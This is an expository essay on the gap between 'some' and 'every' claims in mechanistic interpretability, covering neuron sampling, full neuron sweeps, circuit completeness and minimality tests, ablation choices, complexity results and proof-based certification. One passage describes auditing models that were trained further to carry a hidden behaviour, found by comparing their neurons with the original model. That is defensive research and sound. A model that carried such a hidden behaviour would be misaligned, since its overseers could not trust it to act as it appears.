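Researchers can quickly test each head in a layer with 12 attention heads, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so they often examine a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. What they can conclude from the sample depends on whether the claim is about a share of the neurons or every neuron.

### Estimating a share

In Cammarata's audit of GPT-2 XL, as Hindustan Times reported it, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. That is about 350 neurons, and another 500 would have given a slightly different number. For a share p in a random sample of n, the standard error measures how much the result varies from sample to sample:

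standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.0205

In about 95% of samples, the share is within 1.96 standard errors (here, 4 percentage points) of the true share. The 95% interval is therefore 66% to 74%, or about 203,000 to 227,000 of the model's neurons.

The formula doesn't include the size of the network. (Correcting for size would narrow this interval by less than 0.1%.) A sample of 500 would give an almost equally precise estimate for a network with a billion neurons, which is why sampling suits "most" claims so well. If only half of GPT-2 XL's neurons had one main meaning, the chance of finding 350 or more such neurons in a random sample of 500 would be less than 1 in 10^17.

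The interval accounts only for sampling error, though, not for mistakes in judging the neurons or disagreement about the standard. If a more lenient judge had passed another 50 of the 500, the share would have been 80%, well outside the interval.

### Looking for exceptions

An "every" claim has no tolerance for a small remainder. Suppose the claim is that every neuron in GPT-2 XL is harmless, and a test of 500 random neurons finds no exception. If a share p of all the neurons were harmful, the chance of missing every one of them would be about (1 − p)^500. That chance falls to 5% when

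p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

So the sample rules out, with 95% confidence, that more than 0.6% of the neurons are harmful. But 0.6% of 307,200 is about 1,800 neurons. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size, which gives nearly the same answer.)

Now suppose that exactly ten neurons are harmful. Each has a chance of 500/307,200 of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about

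1 − (1 − 500/307,200)^10 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%. To raise it to 95%, the sample size n has to satisfy

(1 − n/307,200)^10 = 0.05

which gives n = 307,200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 79,500, more than a quarter of the network. The same formulas work for other numbers of exceptions:

| Harmful neurons | Chance that a sample of 500 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 291,840 |
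| 10 | 1.6% | about 79,500 |
| 100 | 15% | about 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 80% | about 920 |

Here the required sample size depends on the size of the network. If a network had ten times as many neurons but still only ten harmful ones, the sample would have to be ten times as large.

A small sample can support an "every" claim if we add a premise about how common exceptions would be. For instance, if we knew that harmful neurons, when present, make up at least 1% of a network's neurons, a random sample of 500 would include at least one with a probability of 99.3%. Finding none in the sample would then support the claim that every neuron is harmless, apart from the small chance that the sample missed the harmful ones. The premise needs its own evidence, which the sample can't provide.

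These figures also assume that the test detects every harmful neuron it is used on. If it detects a harmful neuron only half of the time, and the network contains just one, then even testing every neuron will miss it half of the time.

### Searching where exceptions are likely

Random sampling doesn't use anything we know about where to look. Suppose a search of the labels picks out 3,000 neurons, about 1% of GPT-2 XL, and each harmful neuron has a 50% chance of being among them. If there are ten harmful neurons, the probability that the search picks out at least one is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. For a random sample of 3,000, the probability is 9.3%. A targeted search does better than a random sample whenever it picks out a larger share of the exceptions than of all neurons.

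The 99.9% figure depends on the ten misses being independent. If all ten harmful neurons have misleading labels for the same reason, the search may miss them all. When a targeted search finds nothing, no formula like the ones above gives an upper limit on how many exceptions might remain. A random sample of the neurons it skipped would give such a limit, so it makes sense to use targeted search to find counterexamples and random sampling to estimate how many are left.

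A search through a large set of inputs can miss a neuron's maximum activation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study individual neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe what each one does. New text written from these descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A few such sentences are enough to show that the strongest activation in the collection was not the maximum for those neurons.

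### Are neural networks already clean?

The audit of GPT-2 XL is part of a larger dispute. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons do something people can recognise, and that researchers who blamed superposition for the apparent muddle misread their evidence.

Its best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55 in the 2014 image model InceptionV1, which Cammarata reinterpreted as a V-shape detector. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. It doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

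That is better evidence than a new label alone, because "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table and "cats and cars" does not. Still, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. Whether it has one job or two therefore depends on whether one counts shapes or objects.

Cammarata withdraws a second piece of evidence from the same model. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of them that later neurons could read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

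He then retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together because they lack space, the smallest versions should have done so most, but their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This counts against superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1. Language models have far more to represent, so the explanation has to be tested on them separately.

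### From 1.7% to 90%

For language models, the essay's main evidence is the audit of Qwen3-32B, which put the share of neuron poles with one main job at roughly 90%. Cammarata compares this with the 1.7% of neurons that his project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, by its most generous measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model, tools, standard and unit all differ.

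GPT-2 XL is a better comparison because the 1.7% and the 70% both describe that network. Its weights haven't changed since 2023, so the whole increase comes from better tools and a different standard. We can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed. Scoring the 500 sampled neurons by the 2023 measure would help separate the two effects.

The unit matters because a neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers together, and the result can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds, so the audit treats the two poles as separate things to explain. (In GPT-2 XL, activations hardly go below zero, and the distinction makes little difference.)

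The share of poles with a single main job can be higher than the share of neurons with one at each pole. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then 10–20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron lack one. The other 80–90% of neurons have a single main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

The unit can also be a range of a neuron's activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) ties concepts to such ranges, so one concept might go with moderate values and another with high ones. Changing only the relevant range altered the target concept and damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron did. If each range counts separately, a neuron that looks like an exception may be several units, each tied to one concept.

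It can also be unclear what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks less specific as one includes weaker activations. The auditing tool also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron. In many of those places, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Including weak activations and using a poor tool both make neurons look messier, but only the first effect reflects the neuron's own behavior.

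Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect additional patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this counts as one job or two depends on the definition. The training history explains why the three patterns belong together, but a person who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would reasonably call them unrelated.

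Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, based on strong activations in small samples. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a weaker property than having one main job, because a neuron with three jobs could still have acquired them in an intelligible way. He doesn't put much weight on any single score, and thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter far more than how many neurons pass.

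Nanda thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. Whether the examples are polysemantic is partly a matter of definition, which people can settle only by agreeing on a standard before they count. His doubt about guarantees would remain under any standard that leaves some neurons unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that nobody understands yet amount to roughly 66,000 to 131,000.

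Cammarata's partial answer is that explanations constrain each other, as the entries in a crossword do. If the neurons around an unexplained one are well understood, there are fewer things it could be doing. This seems right, and it makes the unexplained poles less mysterious than they would be in isolation. It is also a reason to map a whole network instead of sampling it, since a random 500 neurons are mostly unrelated to one another.

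The audits don't refute superposition either. In a glossary entry quoted in the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Nanda notes that superposition among neurons implies that some neurons are polysemantic, though polysemantic neurons can exist without it. Refuting superposition this way would therefore require showing that no neuron is polysemantic. If only 90% of neurons are shown not to be, there could still be plenty of superposition among the rest.

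Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues make more modest claims in the essay's technical companion. They group a neuron's activations by the circuits that produce and use them, and call each group a mode. Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all their effect, but some are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They also have a reason to focus on strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that weak activations matter little on average, but it doesn't show that they never matter, which would be an "every" claim about both neurons and inputs.

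### What a neuron adds

A study from Anthropic's fellows program avoids part of the argument about labels by looking at a neuron's output. Whenever a neuron in an MLP is active, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution on input q = a(q) × w

Only the activation a(q) depends on the input. The vector w is fixed, so even a neuron that responds to many different texts can only add a positive or negative multiple of w. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a tool called the J-lens to interpret such vectors, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

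One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on a question about a password-cracking program, which is called John the Ripper, and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the text that activates it, and an automatic label based on that text didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when it is moved to most other layers, which answers the concern that each layer might encode concepts differently.

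The 1% is a share of cases, where a case is one neuron on one input, so it is hard to compare with Cammarata's figures. If 1% of all cases were exceptions, they might all come from 1% of the neurons, and the other 99% would never add two unrelated concepts at once. Or every neuron might add two unrelated concepts at once on 1% of its inputs. "Every neuron adds one concept at a time" is false in both situations, but the share of neurons that are counterexamples is 1% in the first and 100% in the second.

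A neuron that adds the word "John" in contexts about both the apostle and the software does something easy to describe, which is what matters to someone trying to predict the model's answers. This holds even if one argues that "John" is not a single concept because the apostle and the software share only the word.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap then tried using neurons for safety work, choosing them by targeted search instead of random sampling. They searched by the texts that activated the neurons, the neurons' labels and their outputs. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

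Researchers took models that had been trained further to give them a hidden behaviour and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find the behaviour. A targeted search works best when there is good reason to look in a particular place, and here there was, because the further training had to change something to produce the behaviour. An ordinary model doesn't come with a harmless original to compare it with.

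### Pushing every neuron

With enough computing power, sampling is unnecessary. Researchers pushed each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons, one at a time, once up and once down, while asking the model "Who are you?" Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 were off topic.

A random sample of 500 replies would have contained about 19 in which the model took on another identity, enough to estimate their share at between 2% and 6%. But if a particular identity appeared in only one reply, the sample would have had about a 0.06% chance of including it, while the full sweep would include it for certain.

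The sweep can also establish a "no" claim about a complete domain, which no sample could. If an identity is absent from all 884,736 replies, then no neuron, pushed alone in this way, produced it in answer to this question. This conclusion requires no theory of how the model works.

The sweep counts changed replies. One neuron can account for two of them, so the number of neurons responsible is between 17,110 and 34,220. The replies also had to be sorted into categories, and an error rate of only one in a thousand would put nearly 900 of them in the wrong category.

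A different question would need a new sweep. A neuron that doesn't change how the model describes itself might still affect whether the model gives honest advice or writes safe code, and a stronger push might have effects that this one didn't. Asking 1,000 questions in the same way would take 885 million replies and would still cover only those questions.

A push, like patching through a dormant route, can have effects that never occur in ordinary use. A neuron that makes the model call itself a pirate when pushed may play no part in how the model normally identifies itself.

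### Roles that only a combination has

The largest thing missing from the sweep is any test of two neurons together. The number of pairs is

442,368 × 442,367 / 2 ≈ 98 billion

and each pair has four combinations of up and down, which makes about 391 billion replies. That is 442,367 times as many as the sweep recorded. If the sweep had taken a day, testing the pairs at the same speed would take about 1,200 years. Sampling would be a poor substitute here. If ten pairs were dangerous, a random million pairs would include one of them with a probability of about 0.01%.

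Single pushes would be enough if their effects simply added up. Let f(A) be some measure of the model's behaviour when neuron A is pushed, f(B) the same for neuron B, f(A, B) the measure when both are pushed, and f(0) the measure with no push. The interaction between the two neurons is

I(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(0)

When the interaction is zero, the single pushes determine the result for the pair. But a sweep of single neurons measures only the last three terms, so we can't use it to determine whether the interaction is zero. Suppose a dangerous answer requires a score above 1.5, and pushing either neuron alone raises the score from 0 to 1. With these same single-neuron results, pushing both could raise the score to 2 and trigger the answer if the effects add up, or raise it only to 1 if each neuron's effect replaces the other's.

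Removing neurons one at a time has the opposite problem, since it can miss a neuron's role when others make up for its absence. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Personality traits also seem to be spread across many neurons. *DPN-LE*, a method for changing a language model's displayed personality, edits sets of neurons that it finds by comparing activations on text that shows a trait strongly with activations on text that shows it weakly. The study reports that neurons connected with personality also carry general knowledge, and that earlier methods for changing a trait made the model worse overall. Asking whether one of these neurons is "the" neuron for a trait would miss the other neurons involved and the general knowledge that the neuron may carry.

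Even testing every pair of neurons wouldn't be enough if the harm depended on a larger group. For example, a network might have 100 neurons that each add 0.02 to a score when active, and give a dangerous answer when the score exceeds 1. A single neuron would add 0.02 and a pair 0.04, so every neuron and every pair would pass by a wide margin. But the network would give the dangerous answer whenever at least 51 of the neurons were active together.

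Pushing many neurons at once covers combinations faster. A run with 1,000 neurons pushed contains 499,500 pairs, so covering every pair in all four combinations of directions would take at least 784,000 runs, slightly fewer than the single-neuron sweep used. But the replies would be hard to interpret, because the other 998 neurons could hide the effect of a dangerous pair or leave the model unable to answer. The researchers already needed a category for incoherent replies when they pushed only one neuron.

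Most of those combinations would never occur. A model reading real text has many neurons active at once, and the text determines which ones, so someone worried about a harmful combination could search only the groups that are active together on some input. That leaves fewer combinations to check, but the search again depends on which inputs are tested, because a harmful group might be active together only on text that nobody has tried.

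## Claims that mix "every" and "some"

A group of neurons can be harmless on most texts and harmful on one, so a claim about it usually has to cover inputs as well as components. A claim like that has two quantifiers, and swapping them changes its meaning. If c is a component and x is an input:

"Every component matters for some input": ∀c ∃x (c matters on x)

"On some input, every component matters": ∃x ∀c (c matters on x)

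Suppose a model has three attention heads. It needs one only for French, one only for recipes and one only for computer code, and no text contains more than one of these. The claim that every component matters on some input is then true, but the claim that there is a single input on which every component matters is false. The second claim always implies the first, because that single input is one on which each component matters, but this example shows that the first doesn't imply the second.

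"Some component matters on every input" and "On every input, some component matters" differ in the same way. The table lists the tests that would settle each of the four claims.

| Claim | To prove it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every component matters for some input | Find an input for each component | Test one component on every input |
| On some input, every component matters | Test every component on one input | Find, for every input, a component that doesn't matter |
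| Some component matters on every input | Test one component on every input | Find, for each component, an input where it doesn't matter |
| On every input, some component matters | Find, for every input, a component that matters | Test every component on one input |

We can test every component but not every input. Testing can therefore prove but not refute the first two claims, which say "some input", and refute but not prove the last two, which say "every input". This holds wherever those words come in the sentence.

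### A circuit for choosing between two names

The second quantifier can also range over groups of components. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the names task where the model should pick "Mary" over the repeated name "John".

Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others make later heads attend less to "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues measured performance by F, the average gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The full model M had F(M) = 3.56. When they ablated every head outside the circuit C, replacing its output with its average on similar sentences that contained three different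 names, F(C) was 3.10, or 87% of F(M). They call this closeness to the full model's performance faithfulness.

A faithful circuit can still leave out heads that the model relies on. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, F fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads, called backup name movers, to the circuit and looked for a criterion that would reveal any further omissions.

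### Completeness

The criterion they chose is completeness. A circuit C is complete if

∀K ⊆ C: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the whole model without K. A model with three heads shows why "every" is needed. Head E detects the repeated name, head N copies the other name, and head B is a backup for N. The model answers correctly if E works and at least one of N and B works. Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {E, N}.

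| Removed (K) | Circuit's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right |
| E | Wrong | Wrong |
| N | Wrong | Right |
| E and N | Wrong | Wrong |

Only K = {N} reveals that the circuit lacks the backup. Removing nothing and removing the whole circuit both miss it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adopts a shortcut from earlier work, which is to remove the whole circuit once and check that the model fails, because a small sample of subsets can be unreliable. This tests only one instance of an "every" claim, and {E, N} would pass despite lacking the backup.

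With 26 heads there are 2^26 = 67,108,864 subsets, too many for Wang and colleagues to test. They chose subsets in three ways:

- They drew ten at random.
- They removed a whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They built up K greedily, one head at a time. At each step they drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the one that most increased the difference between circuit and model. They ran this search ten times.

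The first two methods found only small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score of 3.56. One subset with a difference that large is enough to refute completeness, on any reasonable meaning of "small".

Unsurprisingly, the random sample missed these subsets. Finding no failures in ten random subsets shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 26% of all subsets fail, so more than 17 million failures could remain. Random selection also tends to remove about half of the heads, while the four greedy subsets that Wang and colleagues list contain between four and seven heads. Only 1.4% of all subsets have seven or fewer. The greedy subsets also mix heads from several classes, so removing one class at a time could not have found them. A later study of the same task, *Neuroplasticity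 and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), states completeness as an "every" claim but tests it only by removing whole classes.

Wang and colleagues couldn't explain what the greedy subsets had in common, so the counterexamples show that something is missing but not what it is. They also compared their full circuit with a simpler one that had no backups and no negative name movers, which are two heads that lower the right name's score. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's average, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. Removing random subsets or whole classes easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large differences for both circuits. The full circuit is therefore a better account of what happens under most removals, but as a claim about every removal it fails about as badly as the simpler one.

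### Minimality

A circuit could be complete simply by including the entire model, so Wang and colleagues also ask whether each head belongs. A circuit is minimal if

∀v ∈ C ∃K ⊆ C∖{v}: |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

For every head v, there must be some set K of other heads such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. In the circuit {E, N, B} from the three-head example, removing N alone changes nothing because B takes over. If B has already been removed, removing N makes the answer wrong, so {B} is a witness for N. Likewise, {N} is a witness for B. Removing E makes a large difference on its own, so its K can be empty.

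Swapping the quantifiers would require one K that works for every head. K can't contain the head being tested, so only the empty set is eligible for every head. The swapped claim therefore means that removing any single head from the intact circuit makes a large difference, which is false for N and B, and a criterion in that form would exclude every backup.

For the real circuit, Wang and colleagues list a witness for each of the 26 heads. These are four of them (head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero):

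| Head | Class | Removed first (K) | F before removing the head | F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 0.10 and 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 5.9 | Induction | Both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.33 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All other name movers and the negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The 26 witnesses prove that the circuit is minimal if a change of 1% of the model's original score counts as large. If the threshold were 5%, five of the backup heads would have no witness on the list. That wouldn't refute minimality, because the effect might be larger for some other K. Refuting it would require choosing one head and trying all 33,554,432 subsets of the other 25.

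The witness for head 9.6 is odd because removing the head improved the score. The formula counts changes in either direction, so a witness proves that a head affects the score, but the head may be lowering it.

Other definitions of minimality differ mainly in their quantifiers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) orders four of them from weakest to strongest. All four require the circuit to be faithful.

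| Kind of minimality | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network is smaller |

The second and third can differ when components cancel out. Suppose three components output y, x and x, and the network combines them with XOR to give y. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x doesn't. The circuit is therefore locally minimal, even though two of its three components are unnecessary.

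Completeness conflicts with all but the weakest of these kinds of minimality. In the three-head example, {E, N} is subset-minimal but incomplete, and adding B makes it complete but no longer even locally minimal. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict to "or" gates, where any one of several components is enough. The smallest faithful circuit keeps only one branch of each such gate. Most search methods start from a normal run and spoil components, so they tend to miss the other branches. Starting from a spoiled run and restoring components finds every branch of an "or" gate but misses parts of "and" gates, where restoring one component does nothing until the others work too. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two methods.

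### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests, none of which requires a search through subsets:

- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
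- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. The circuit for the names task failed all three, and removing about 20% of its edges hardly affected its faithfulness. The circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

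Shi and colleagues test minimality differently from Wang and colleagues, so the failure on minimality may not contradict Wang and colleagues' result. Shi and colleagues remove each edge from the otherwise intact circuit, which corresponds to an empty K. An edge that leads to a backup head could look useless in that test and still matter once the main heads are removed. The failures are also more informative than passes would have been. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss one.

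F is an average over sentences, so none of these results is about every sentence. Wang and colleagues found that adding a second mention of "Mary" before the final clause made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) requires more of a circuit than a good average, and searches for heads to add to the published circuit so that it also reproduces the model's mistakes. The choice of sentences can also affect which circuit researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes the circuits that one automated method finds.

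### The choice of ablation

"The circuit is faithful" doesn't specify how researchers removed the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the names circuit fixed and varied the method of removal. Wang and colleagues had ablated heads at particular positions in the sentence, using average activations, and got 87%. Ablating edges in the same way gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name above the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model did. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

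The score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's score gaps on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's performance. But if we calculate the percentage for each sentence first, we get 200% and 80%, which average 140%. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average close to 100% while scoring far too high on some sentences and far too low on others.

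These methods can disagree without one being right and the others wrong. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge seems necessary. But positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

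The choice of ablation method thus adds a third quantifier. "The circuit is faithful under some ablation" is a weak claim, because a researcher can try several and report the best. "The circuit is faithful under every ablation" is probably too strong to hold for any interesting circuit. It makes more sense to name one ablation and explain why it suits the question. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely.

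### A retest with every subset of 14 heads

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the names task but used activation patching instead of ablation. It patched one group of heads at a time and counted a success when the model's answer changed to match. It did this for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small, and in five models with the same design but different random seeds.

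GPT-2 small needed three heads to reach the required success rate, and each of the other models needed two. This doesn't make the other 23 heads in the published circuit unnecessary, because Wang and colleagues test which heads can produce the answer with the rest of the model switched off, while He and colleagues test which heads carry the answer with the rest of the model running normally.

"Three heads are enough" is a "some" claim, and one successful trio proves it. "Three heads are needed" adds the claim that every smaller group fails. He et al. checked that too, by testing all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs.

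They also worked out how many trials such claims need. Each group's success rate is an estimate, so a trial that supports the claim might do so by luck. For a "some" claim, the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the best witness's distance from the threshold. A group that clears the threshold by 2 percentage points needs about four times as many trials as one that clears it by 4. In seven newer language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, after registering the claims and the number of trials they expected to need. These claims are about average success rates, so they are much easier to establish than claims about every prompt.

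### How hard the searches are in principle

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask how the work of finding circuits grows with the size of the network. They study multi-layer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a component. Two of their problems differ by one quantifier:

- **Local:** is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on input x?
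- **Global:** is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on every input?

The local problem has the form ∃C and is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed answer quickly by running the circuit once, but no known algorithm always finds an answer quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such algorithm exists.

The global problem has the form ∃C ∀x, and a proposed circuit can no longer be checked quickly. A network with 100 on-or-off inputs has 2^100 possible inputs, and a disagreement on one of them rules the circuit out. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Roughly, even a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly would still have to search among circuits. The claim "some circuit is complete" has the same pattern, ∃C ∀K, where K stands for a removal instead of an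 input.

An extra quantifier doesn't always add a level. Minimality has the form ∀v ∃K, but v ranges over only 26 heads, so checking it takes 26 separate searches. The difficulty rises when both quantifiers range over exponentially many things.

For many of these problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal answer, whether that means a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest or within any chosen percentage of its size. These problems remain hard when the network is shallow and, at least under standard assumptions, when the algorithm is allowed to fail occasionally.

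Some weaker questions remain easy. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one component whose removal breaks it, and a binary search can find one:

1. Put the components in any order, and consider the circuits made of the first one, the first two, and so on.
2. The empty circuit fails and the full network succeeds, so at some point adding one component must turn a failure into a success.
3. Test the circuit halfway along. If it fails, look in the later half for such a point, and otherwise in the earlier half.
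4. Repeat until only one component separates a failure from a success.

This would take 19 tests for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. The search is fast because step 2 already guarantees that a witness exists.

Adolfi and colleagues also consider whether a behaviour survives the removal of each subset of a chosen group. This resembles completeness, and checking it is manageable when the group is small, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets.

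Their worst-case hardness results show that no efficient method works on every network, but the networks that defeat a method may be nothing like trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues reply that we know too little about real networks to assume they have structure that makes the problem easier, and that the unreliable results of existing methods suggest real cases are hard too. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing because Miller and colleagues give another reason methods could disagree, which is that different ablations define different tasks.

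Worst-case results also don't determine how much computation a test takes at a particular size. On 100 sentences, a full test of completeness for the 26-head circuit would take about 13 billion runs, which is a large but feasible job for a model as small as GPT-2. Each extra head doubles the number of runs, so a 40-head circuit would take 16,384 times as many.

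## Proof in place of testing

A computer could test all 67 million subsets of a 26-head circuit, but nobody can run a language model on every possible text. To establish an "every" claim about texts, or about a continuous range of activations, researchers need an argument that covers cases they haven't run.

### Three ways to cover every case

Mathematicians usually prove an "every" claim by reasoning about an arbitrary case, using only facts that hold for all of them. This sometimes works for transformers. Before an attention or MLP block in GPT-2 reads the residual stream, an operation called LayerNorm rescales the stream's d coordinates so that they add up to 0 and their squares add up to d. (A learned scale and offset follow, which we can ignore here.) Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the fact that no rescaled coordinate can then be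 larger than √(d − 1):

1. Suppose one coordinate equals a. The other d − 1 coordinates must add up to −a.
2. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least a²/(d − 1).
3. Therefore a² + a²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which simplifies to a² ≤ d − 1.

For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the limit is about 27.7. The argument doesn't depend on the text, so it holds for every text. But it doesn't depend on the weights either, so it can't help us tell a harmless network from a harmful one.

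Researchers can also limit a claim to a finite set of cases and test every one. Running a model on all 1,280 prompts in a list can prove a claim about those prompts, just as pushing all 442,368 neurons showed how each push affected one answer. Researchers would have to test any prompt outside the list separately.

A proof can also rely on a small sufficient set, which must contain a counterexample if there is one. The end of a transformer provides a simple example, because the score for each possible next token t is a weighted sum of the final residual stream r:

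score of t = u_t · r + b_t

Suppose the model prefers token y to token t by a margin m. We want to know whether changing each coordinate of r by at most e could reverse that preference. There are infinitely many such changes, but a change η alters the margin by (u_y − u_t) · η. This is lowest when every coordinate of η has size e and the opposite sign to the corresponding difference in weights. The worst change therefore lowers the margin by exactly

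e × Σᵢ |u_y,i − u_t,i|

Here is an example with three coordinates, where the model is choosing between a single and a double quotation mark, the offsets b are zero and e is 0.1:

| Coordinate | Weight for single | Weight for double | Difference | Value in r | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

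The single mark's margin is (1.5 × 0.4) − (2 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. The sizes of the differences add up to 4, so the worst change lowers the margin by 0.4 and the single mark still wins. It would win for any e below 0.5/4 = 0.125. Checking this one worst case is enough to cover all of the infinitely many allowed changes. With more candidate tokens, we would need to check one worst case for each competitor.

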